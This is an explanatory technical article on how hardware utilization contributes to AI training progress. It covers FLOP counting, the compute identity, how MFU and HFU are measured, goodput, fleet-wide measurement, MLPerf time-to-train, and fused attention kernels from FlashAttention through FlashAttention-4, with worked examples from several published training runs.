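# How much better use of hardware has contributed to AI progress

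## Chips, peak speed, utilization and effective compute

Training a large AI model is a single calculation that runs on thousands of specialized chips at once, usually for weeks. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google. No training run reaches the chips' advertised top speed. Hardware utilization is the share of that speed that goes into training the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts it at 20% to 60% for language models. Engineers raise utilization by rewriting the programs that run on each chip and by changing how the chips divide the work. They also switch to shorter number formats, which chips process faster.

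Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Better utilization gets more FLOP out of chips a developer already has. Its contribution to AI progress is hard to estimate, partly because analysts usually track compute and algorithms, and may count utilization under either.

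### What a training run computes

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, neural networks whose arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, and a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would have changed the error. An optimizer then adjusts the parameters slightly.

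In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number and the result goes into a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications of the same size for every one in the forward pass. One gives the correction for the layer's own parameters, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives the resulting rule matrix by matrix:

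training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule fits a dense transformer, in which every token passes through every parameter. A mixture of experts (MoE) sends each token through only some of its parameters, so only those active parameters count.

The rule also omits part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. The ratio of the omitted part to all other computation is roughly T / (8D), where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the model's width (how many numbers represent one token inside it). For a width of about 8,000, the omitted part equals the rest only at around 64,000 tokens, and most training text is much shorter than that. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 ×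 10²⁵ from a detailed count. The factor of 6 in the rule varies more across models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, gives an empirical range of 5 to 8.

This count depends only on the model and the data, not on the chips or how fast they do the work.

### The compute identity

The same total follows from the hardware side:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak throughput × utilization × time

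Peak throughput is the FLOP/s that a chip's specification gives for a stated number format. For Nvidia's H100 it is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. Utilization here means the FLOP/s that the model's own mathematics requires at the observed training speed, divided by that peak. (Practitioners call this model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, and they differ over what goes into it.)

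*Transformer Math 101* (2023), a guide from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, sets the two counts equal, so anyone who knows all but one of the terms can solve for the missing one. In practice, outsiders have to guess some of the terms, but Erben and colleagues report that the two methods still agree within a factor of two.

Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. It needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and runs them at 25% utilization. They deliver 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the run takes 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days. Doubling utilization then has the same effect as doubling the chips:

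| | Chips | Utilization | Delivered FLOP/s | Days to finish the run | FLOP in 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 25% | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 28 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Better software | 10,000 | 50% | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 14 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| More chips | 20,000 | 25% | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 14 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The developer can finish two weeks early or use the full 28 days to train on twice as many tokens. The two routes don't cost the same, and the figures in the last row are somewhat optimistic because a larger cluster has more data to exchange and often runs at lower utilization.

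A recent training run fell far below its chips' peak speed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives every term of the identity for the pretraining of Beam, an MoE model with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens. By the 6× rule, the pretraining needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At full peak, the chips would have delivered 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times what the model needed.

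The difference arises because utilization averaged 18% over the steps the chips executed (21% when the run was going steadily), and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Multiplying everything out gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within about 8% of the figure from parameters and tokens. Over the whole 21.9 days, the computation that went into the final model was roughly 13% of what the chips could have done at peak speed.

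### Why chips fall short of peak

Peak throughput assumes that a chip's multiplying circuits never pause. Even on large matrix multiplications, the work that suits these circuits best, Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach 80–85% of the advertised figure, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Most of a training run's shortfall from peak has other causes.

Memory bandwidth is one reason chips run below their peak speed. Parameters and intermediate results sit in the chip's main memory and must be moved to the circuits that do the arithmetic. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in BF16 but can move only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it must do about 300 operations per byte moved to keep those circuits fully busy. A large matrix multiplication can reach that ratio because the chip loads a block of parameters once and applies it to every token in the batch. A few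 hundred tokens per copy of the model are enough. A dot product of two long vectors does only about half an operation per byte, so its speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth.

A transformer has many small operations of this kind between its big multiplications, such as normalization, which rescales intermediate values to keep them in a steady range. These operations add little to the FLOP count but a lot to the running time. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, timed individual operations on an Nvidia A100 and found that some took ten times as long as others for the same number of FLOP. They also altered ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Removing its normalization steps made it much faster with almost no change in FLOP. Splitting its large matrices into products of smaller ones cut the FLOP substantially but made it slower, because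 the chip had to move more data and start more separate programs. Starting a program takes a fixed amount of time, which is why very small matrix products in their tests took about the same time regardless of how much arithmetic they contained.

Traffic between chips can also leave circuits idle. A large model needs more arithmetic than one chip could finish in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work across many chips, which must exchange parameters, corrections and intermediate results. Well-written software sends this data while the arithmetic goes on, but if the transfers take longer than the arithmetic, the circuits idle for the difference. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how the developer divides the work. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* plans a run of a 70-billion-parameter model on 8,960 chips with about 4 million tokens per step. Communication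 limits the run if the chips split only the batch and each fetches parameters as it needs them, but arithmetic becomes the limit if groups of four chips also share each matrix multiplication.

These causes interact. During Beam's pretraining, a normalization program took up so much of each GPU that the communication programs could not run at the same time. Reflection AI replaced it with a faster version that left room for them, and each training step took 10% less time. By the compute identity, this change sped up training about as much as adding 680 GPUs to the 6,144 would have.

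Finally, training sometimes stops completely. Chips fail, and a single failure can stop the whole run because every chip depends on results from others. Beam's pretraining needed 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step and about another half hour to return to 90% of normal speed. The run also lost any work done since its last saved state.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

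Developers can also get better models through algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a new method's compute-equivalent gain as f if the method needs C / f FLOP to reach the performance that an old method reaches with C FLOP. The paper lets f vary with C because some innovations help more in larger runs. Its main example is the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, an older type of language network, was about 8-fold at one performance threshold and 29-fold at a more demanding one.

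Effective compute combines the two routes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines it as the gain in efficiency multiplied by training compute, and counts better data as well as better algorithms in the gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same quantity from the other end, as the raw computation that would have given equal performance without any algorithmic innovation. With the compute identity written in, it becomes:

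effective compute = (chips × peak throughput × utilization × time) × efficiency gain

Utilization belongs inside the bracket, with the factors that determine how many FLOP the chips deliver. A program that computes the same numbers faster doesn't change what the model learns from each token, so the run still needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same performance, but it finishes sooner. Filtering the training data lets the model reach a given performance with fewer FLOP, but it doesn't raise utilization. Bartoldson and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which an algorithmic speedup changes the "semantics of the training program" and improvements to hardware or implementation do not. A single change can still affect both factors. For example, their altered ResNet-50 needs fewer FLOP but takes longer to run.

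In the example of the 10,000 chips, doubling utilization raises training compute to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and leaves algorithmic efficiency unchanged. Doubling algorithmic efficiency instead leaves training compute at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In both cases the cluster produces 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in 28 days, and the models should be about equally capable. Someone who knows only the cluster, the dates and the model's test scores cannot tell which improvement was made.

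Whether a gain in utilization counts as more compute or better algorithms depends on how the analyst measures compute. An analyst who multiplies parameters by tokens, or who knows the utilization the run achieved, will record more compute. One who starts from money or chip-hours will tend to see better algorithms. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, counts running a model more efficiently on its hardware as a "compute multiplier", alongside changes to the model's architecture. He measures these multipliers by what a given capability costs to train, and notes that his team's 2020 estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.68× a year, left out this kind of efficiency. Official definitions also leave the classification unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes software in its definition of compute, but defines algorithmic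 advances as whatever improves the conversion of computational resources into performance, which could also cover a faster program.

Estimates of training compute can also miss gains in utilization. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates training compute from chips, time and peak throughput, and suggests 30% as a reasonable baseline for utilization. If real utilization rises from 30% to 45% between two runs and the analyst assumes 30% for both, the estimate leaves out the improvement. The second model will then look surprisingly good for its recorded compute, and a statistical comparison may wrongly attribute the difference to better algorithms. Epoch AI left utilization out of a breakdown of compute growth, which covers chip speed, chip numbers and training time, because only 22 of the models had utilization figures and the trend among them was slight, about 1.1× a year.

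Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, finds the same gap in scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its training compute. These formulas take compute as given, so the efficiency that delivered it is "hidden rather than absent". Lu would keep the definition of compute fixed and track efficiency separately, because otherwise it is hard to tell an engineering gain from a change in how compute is counted.

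Mixing the two ways of counting creates the opposite error. If a forecaster estimates compute from parameters and tokens, the estimate already reflects a doubling of utilization. Multiplying it by an efficiency gain that someone else calculated from training costs, which also includes the doubling, makes a twofold improvement appear fourfold in the forecast.

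## How utilization is measured and what the figures leave out

Developers can easily record how many tokens per second their chips process, but that speed depends on the size of the model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU and a 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960. The larger model was about four times slower mainly because each token took nearly four times as much arithmetic. Both runs used about the same share of the chips' peak speed, 43% and 41%. This share is called model FLOPs utilization (MFU), a measure Google introduced in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model.

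### From tokens per second to MFU

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates Google's formula for MFU, which comes to:

MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LHQT) / P

P is the peak throughput of all the chips together, and the bracket gives the FLOP per token. N is the number of parameters, so 6N is the usual 6 FLOP per parameter. The second term adds the attention arithmetic that this rule omits. L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (units that each compare tokens in their own way) in each layer, Q the size of a head and T the length of the text in tokens. In each layer, the forward pass scores a token against all T tokens and then combines information from them according to the scores. Each operation takes 2HQT FLOP, for a total of 4HQT, and the backward pass adds another 8HQT.

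Meta trained LLaMA 65B, released in 2023, on 2,048 Nvidia A100 GPUs at about 380 tokens per second per GPU. The model has 80 layers, H × Q (the number of attention heads times the dimension of each) is 8,192, and the training sequences were 2,048 tokens long. The parameters account for 3.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and attention for another 0.16 × 10¹¹. An A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so it could process at most 768 tokens per second. The MFU was therefore 380 / 768, or 49.5%. Leaving out attention would lower it to 47.5%.

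A difference of two percentage points hardly matters, but the attention term is much larger in small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counts attention as 18.8% of FLOP in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 26.5% in one with 130 million, both on texts of 4,096 tokens. A developer who leaves attention out would report an MFU about a quarter lower for the smaller model at the same speed.

Mistakes in the FLOP count can cause much larger errors. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) describes a 288-GPU MoE job whose reported MFU of 54.27% seemed to make it one of the best in the company's clusters. An MoE divides its tokens among subnetworks called experts, and this model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to them. The training software counted the experts' work as if they had handled all 2,048. With the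 correct count, MFU was 18.45%.

### Repeated operations and HFU

The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Large models often produce more of them than the chips' memory can hold, so developers keep some and have the chips recalculate the rest. If every layer repeats its forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts all 8, while MFU counts only the 6 that the model requires.

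Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* gives an HFU of 57.8% for PaLM, and Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* gives an MFU of 46% for the same run. So about a fifth of the operations the chips performed were repeats. Google prefers MFU because, unlike HFU, it translates directly into training speed.

The experiments in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) show this. The new method divided more of the intermediate results among the chips and recomputed only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. For a trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s, it cut the time for a training step from 94.4 seconds with full recomputation to 71.5, making training 32% faster. The paper reports an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0% for the faster version. The step times imply that the slower version's MFU was about 43%.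 But full recomputation performs 8 FLOP for every 6 that MFU counts, so the slower version's HFU was already about 57%. The chips were equally busy in both versions, so HFU would have shown no gain.

Developers still use full recomputation when a model would not otherwise fit in memory. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that recomputing every block of layers reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth. They report "useful" FLOP/s, which exclude the recomputation. Others are less careful, and some figures labeled MFU are closer to HFU.

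### Which peak to divide by

Pedersen and colleagues reconstruct the H100's advertised BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) from the chip's design: 132 processing units, each performing 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Under heavy load, the chip's power and temperature controls slow the clock. During a long series of large matrix multiplications, an H100's clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second. At that rate, the chip could deliver at most about 730 TFLOP/s, even if its circuits were always busy.

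Some developers therefore also compare their speed with what matrix multiplication reaches in practice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 128 H100s and measured an average of 558 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 56% of the advertised peak of 989, but 70% of 794.5, a published estimate of the most that matrix multiplication can achieve on an H100. Engineers can use the 70% figure to judge how much speed they could still gain from better software. But it doesn't belong in the compute identity, because multiplying it by the advertised peak would overestimate the FLOP by a quarter.

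The 558 TFLOP/s figure probably includes repeated operations. O'Brien and colleagues give about 15,632 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens. At 558 TFLOP/s, the GPUs would have performed 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 8.3 per parameter per token, which is close to the 8 expected with full recomputation. Their settings also list checkpointing, the usual name for recomputation, as enabled. If we count only the operations the model required, the same totals give an MFU of about 44%, or 41% without attention.

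Nvidia often advertises a peak for sparse matrices, in which half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. This peak is twice the dense one, and ordinary training can't use it, so measuring against it halves the reported utilization. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from Nvidia's figure of 360,000 TFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, divides by 72 to get 5,000, and halves that to get a dense peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU.

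Applied to the *Deep Ignorance* run, these choices give anything from 28% to 70%:

| Speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 558, as reported | 1,978 (sparse) | 28% |
| 558, as reported | 989 (dense) | 56% |
| 558, as reported | 794.5 (best matrix multiplication) | 70% |
| 436, without repeated operations | 989 (dense) | 44% |
| 405, also without attention | 989 (dense) | 41% |

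MFU also compares each chip only with its own peak. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model at 51% MFU on four RTX 4090 gaming cards, against 29% on Nvidia's professional L40S cards. These percentages don't show which cards trained the model faster. MFU also depends on which number format's peak is used. Tao and colleagues' best rate on B300 GPUs, 858 TFLOP/s partly in 8-bit arithmetic, is 38% of the 16-bit peak but 19% of the 8-bit peak.

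### The conventions behind Beam's 21%

Reflection AI explains in unusual detail how it calculated utilization for Beam. It applies the 6× rule only to the active parameters, which are less than 5% of the model's 501 billion. These include the final layer, which turns the model's output into predictions, but not the table that converts incoming tokens into numbers. The calculation leaves out attention, which made up about 2% of the FLOP in pretraining. The pretraining run repeated no operations, so MFU and HFU are the same except for small differences in what they count. The denominator is the chip's peak throughput for dense 16-bit operations.

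Measured this way, the steady-state MFU of 21% corresponds to about 3,400 tokens per second per GPU. The 18% average is lower because training ran slowly after each restart. The 21% figure is the right one to compare with another developer's steady-state MFU, and the 18% figure is the right starting point for estimating total FLOP.

MFU fell further in midtraining, a later stage in which Beam learned from longer texts. The median was 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with up to 512,000. Attention takes up a growing share of the arithmetic as texts get longer. If Reflection AI left attention out of the formula here too, as its general description suggests, part of this fall comes from uncounted arithmetic rather than idle chips. The company warns against treating such differences as differences in efficiency unless the figures count tokens and phases of execution in the same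 way.

### Goodput and lost time

MFU usually covers only the time when training steps are running. Reflection AI defines goodput as the time spent on steps that remain in the final model's history, divided by the total elapsed time. Time spent detecting a failure, finding replacement chips, restarting the software and loading the last saved state lowers goodput, as does time spent on steps that are lost when the run returns to that state.

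Beam's goodput was 77% over the whole of pretraining. Reflection AI relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with fixes to its alerts, saving schedule and detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which gave 26% more retained training time per day with no change in MFU.

Goodput also depends on which time is counted. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, and excluding that time would raise Beam's goodput to about 83%. The slow period after a restart counts as productive time, so it lowers the average MFU instead of goodput. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before regaining full speed. Reflection AI estimates that a typical restart sets training back by roughly an hour in total, but goodput reflects only the time before the first new step and any lost progress.

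Some measuring tools leave out even the waiting within a step. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, calculates MFU on Google's TPUs by dividing the model's FLOP by the time during which the operations that perform those FLOP are running. If chips spend a third of each step waiting for data from one another, with no such operation running, the lost time doesn't lower this figure, though it would lower one based on tokens per second.

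### Measuring a whole fleet

Published MFU figures mostly come from carefully tuned runs, and MFU in everyday work can be much lower. When Nvidia reviewed a group of its own large clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% that the reviewers considered healthy. That average leaves out about 80% of the workloads, which didn't report MFU.

Pedersen and colleagues therefore built a measure from counters inside the chips. It multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are executing instructions by the ratio of the current clock speed to the maximum. The calculation uses no information about the model, so a mistaken FLOP formula can't distort it. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, average utilization was 25.0% according to the counters and 25.1% according to the jobs' own reports. But the two figures differed by about 6 percentage points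 on a typical job, and their correlation was 0.53. The correlation rose to 0.78 once the team excluded 82 jobs with faulty FLOP counts.

Engineers can use utilization counters to find waste they weren't looking for. On a 256-GPU robotics job, low utilization led engineers to a debugging option that someone had left on. The option made the GPUs wait for checks running on CPUs, and turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold.

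But the counters register everything the matrix circuits do, whether or not the model needs it. Chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, which typically adds a few percent to the work for large matrices. The counters also include repeated operations. In one job, the software reported 26% MFU and the counters showed 34%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to recomputation, and including it raised the software's figure to 33%. By Google's definition, 26% was the MFU and 33% is the HFU, though Pedersen and colleagues present the change as correcting an error. The counters are therefore better for checking whether chips are busy than for judging how fast a model is training.

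### Time to train

Another approach is to time the training instead of counting FLOPs. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a specified model on a specified dataset to a fixed level of quality. One of its tests uses Llama 3.1 405B and ends when the model's prediction error on web text falls to a set value. Training times vary from run to run, so participants repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. The remaining uncertainty is roughly 5% for most tests and 2.5% for those with images.

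The benchmark has two divisions, which roughly separate delivered compute from algorithms. In the Closed division, everyone must train the same model, so results depend on the chips, their number and the software. If a run happens to need fewer passes through the data than the reference version with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its time to reflect the expected number of passes. The Open division allows a different model, so a better algorithm can also shorten the time.

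Time to train can reveal a problem that MFU doesn't show. Suppose a shorter number format makes each step 30% faster, but rounding errors make the model need 40% more steps. MFU rises, but training takes longer. But a single training time doesn't show how much of a speedup came from faster chips, better software, or a larger cluster. MLPerf's tests are also much shorter than a production run, so they reveal little about goodput over weeks of failures and restarts. Google said it introduced MFU partly because MLPerf didn't yet represent models as large as PaLM. The benchmark's 405-billion-parameter test has since narrowed that gap.

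### When lower MFU means faster training

MFU depends on the model as well as on the engineers' skill. Google cautions that PaLM's 46% is not directly comparable with other models' figures, because PaLM runs two parts of each layer in parallel, which suits the chips better. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* reports up to 70.5% for a 13-billion-parameter model, and notes that the model's large vocabulary of 128,000 tokens may inflate the figure. A higher MFU from either design choice does not by itself show that the model learns more per hour.

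Rearranged, the compute identity gives the chip time needed to reach a given performance, which is what a developer pays for:

chip time = FLOP needed / (peak throughput × MFU)

A new architecture can change both the FLOP needed and MFU. *OLMoE* (2024) compares a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and an MoE that has 6.9 billion but uses only 1.3 billion for each token. Both trained on 128 H100s with the same data and used about the same number of FLOP per token. The MoE reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens, and so about a third of the FLOP. But it processed only 23,600 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 37,500 for the dense model. By the 6× rule, those speeds correspond to MFUs of about 19% and 30%. The MoE ran at 63% of the dense model's speed but needed only about a third of the tokens, so it reached the same performance in a little over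 half the time despite its lower MFU.

The MoE's MFU is low partly because MFU counts only the active parameters, while memory use, parameter updates and some of the traffic between chips depend on all the parameters. In early tests by Tao and colleagues, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed.

A training run that needs fewer FLOP doesn't always need less hardware, because it may use the hardware less efficiently. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares four MoE training runs whose MFU ranged from 69% to 100% of the best run's. The run with the lowest MFU learned the most per FLOP. The paper then divides each run's FLOP by its MFU to show how much chip capacity the run used. The run at 84% of the best MFU got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same hardware as the run at 69%, which was enough to affect the ranking.

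The choice of measure also affects estimates of progress. OLMoE's design yields a threefold gain when measured in FLOP, but slightly less than a twofold gain when measured in GPU-hours. The threefold figure is right as a measure of algorithmic progress, but only if the analyst also records the fall in utilization. A forecast that combined the threefold gain with the dense model's 30% MFU would overstate the MoE's effective compute by a factor of about 1.6.

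## Fused kernels

A chip's matrix circuits often sit idle because data reaches them too slowly. Engineers can therefore speed up training on the same chips by moving less data, without changing the model's mathematics. Their main tool is the fused kernel. A kernel is a program that runs on the chip and carries out one step of the computation. A fused kernel combines several steps, so intermediate results don't have to travel to main memory and back.

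### Memory traffic and arithmetic intensity

A GPU has several levels of memory, and the faster levels hold much less. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, give these figures for Nvidia's H100:

| Memory | Size | Bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GiB | 3.35 |
| Cache for the whole chip | 50 MiB | 12 |
| Shared memory inside the 132 processing units | 228 KiB each, about 29 MiB in total | 31 |

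The chip manages the cache by itself, but programmers decide what goes into shared memory.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. A kernel needs an intensity of about 300 operations per byte to keep the H100's matrix circuits busy, but about 32 operations per byte are enough for data already in shared memory.

Suppose a layer multiplies every number by a constant, adds another constant, and then replaces negative results with zero. In BF16, each number takes two bytes. Three separate kernels would each read and write two bytes per number, so they would move 12 bytes to perform three operations. A fused kernel reads the number once, does all three operations and writes the result, which moves 4 bytes. Its arithmetic intensity is still under 1 operation per byte, so memory traffic still determines the running time,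 which falls by about two-thirds.

Compilers can fuse simple chains like this automatically. But the backward pass needs many of the intermediate results, so in training the fused kernel often has to write them to main memory anyway. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this for attention, which produces the largest intermediate results in a transformer when texts are long.

### Attention without the score matrix

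In each attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a vector of d numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

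For a text of N tokens, each attention head computes N² scores. With 8,192 tokens and d = 128, the queries of one head contain about a million numbers and the scores 67 million. A standard implementation uses three kernels. The first writes all the scores to main memory, the second reads them and writes the weights, and the third reads the weights and combines the values. A matrix of N² numbers therefore crosses the slow link to main memory four times.

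Fusing the three kernels is difficult because softmax divides by a sum over the whole row of scores, and the row is too long to keep on the chip along with everything else. FlashAttention works through the row in blocks and corrects its running totals as it goes. For each query it keeps the highest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o). Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, gives the simplest form of the procedure:

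1. Load a block of queries into on-chip memory. Set m to minus infinity, and ℓ and o to zero.
2. Load a block of keys and values, and calculate the scores s for that block.
3. Set m′ to the larger of m and the highest new score.
4. Replace ℓ with e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′), and o with e^(m − m′) × o + Σ e^(s − m′) × v, where v is the value that belongs to each score. Then replace m with m′.
5. Discard the scores and repeat from step 2 with the next block. After the last block, write o / ℓ to main memory.

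Subtracting the highest score keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the number format. It doesn't affect the result, because the same factor appears in o and ℓ and cancels.

For example, a query might have scores 2 and 4 in the first block and 5 and 1 in the second. After the first block, the maximum m is 4 and the sum ℓ is e⁻² + 1, or 1.135. The second block raises the maximum to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹ to get 0.418, then adds 1 + e⁻⁴ for the new scores, for a total of 1.436. Calculating the sum over all four scores at once gives the same number, but the kernel never had to hold all four at the same time. The final weights are 0.035, 0.256, 0.696 and 0.013.

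The backward pass needs the weights again. FlashAttention recalculates them block by block from the queries and keys, with the help of the saved totals, instead of reading a stored matrix. This adds some arithmetic. Dao and colleagues compared the two methods on an A100, using the attention layer of a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Forward and backward pass | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
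|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The fused kernel did 13% more arithmetic than the standard method but ran almost six times as fast. At the A100's bandwidth of 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second, moving the standard method's 40.3 GB takes at least 20 milliseconds, about half of its total time, while moving the fused kernel's 4.4 GB takes 2 to 3 milliseconds.

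Dao and colleagues also trained whole models on eight A100s. GPT-2 medium took 21 days with Hugging Face's widely used code, 11.5 days with Nvidia's more optimized Megatron-LM, and 6.9 days with FlashAttention, a speedup of 3-fold or 1.7-fold depending on the baseline. The final prediction error was about the same in all three runs. With FlashAttention, BERT-large, an older language model, reached its target accuracy in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 minutes for Nvidia's record-setting entry in an MLPerf benchmark. This 15% gain is the smallest of these, partly because Nvidia had already tuned its code for the benchmark and the texts were only 512 tokens long.

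Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Their methods used fewer FLOP, but many were no faster in practice because they didn't reduce memory traffic enough. On a set of tests with texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, one of the approximations, Linformer, trained 2.5 times as fast as a standard transformer but averaged 54.9% accuracy. FlashAttention trained 2.4 times as fast and averaged 59.8%, about the same as the standard transformer's 59.3%.

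Developers can also use the time saved to train on longer texts. Training GPT-2 small on texts of 4,096 tokens took 3.6 days with FlashAttention, while training it on texts of 1,024 tokens took 4.7 days with Megatron-LM. The longer texts lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to 17.5. A kernel can therefore lead to a better model without changing the mathematics, by making a more demanding training setup practical.

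### FlashAttention on successive chips

The first FlashAttention reached 25–40% of the A100's peak, compared with 80–90% for a well-tuned matrix multiplication. Dao traced part of the gap to operations other than matrix multiplication. The A100 can do 312 TFLOP/s in its matrix circuits but only 19.5 TFLOP/s elsewhere, so each of these other operations takes 16 times as long. FlashAttention-2 does fewer of them, mainly by leaving the division by ℓ until the end. It also spreads long texts over more of the chip's processing units and moves less data within each one. On the A100 it reached 73% of peak in the forward pass and 63% in the backward pass.

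The same code ran at up to 335 TFLOP/s on an H100, about a third of that chip's peak. The H100 has dedicated hardware that can copy data or multiply matrices while other circuits keep working, but version 2 did not use this ability. Exponentials had also become a larger obstacle. According to Shah and colleagues, the H100 can perform 989 trillion matrix FLOP per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. In a typical forward pass, the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix multiplications, so a chip that alternates between the two spends a third of its time on exponentials.

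Version 3 therefore splits the threads (the chip's parallel streams of instructions) into two groups, so that one calculates exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 TFLOP/s to 620–640. With further changes, version 3 reached 740 TFLOP/s (75% of peak), and later 840 (85%).

Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, redesigned the kernel for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. The Blackwell B200 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, more than twice the H100's, but each of its processing units still calculates only 16 exponentials per clock cycle. Zadouri and colleagues estimate that a block of 256 queries and 128 keys needs 2,048 cycles for the matrix multiplications and the same number for the exponentials. FlashAttention-4 calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial formula on the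 chip's general-purpose circuits. It also skips most of the corrections to the running totals, rescaling them only when a new maximum would change them by more than a factor of 256.

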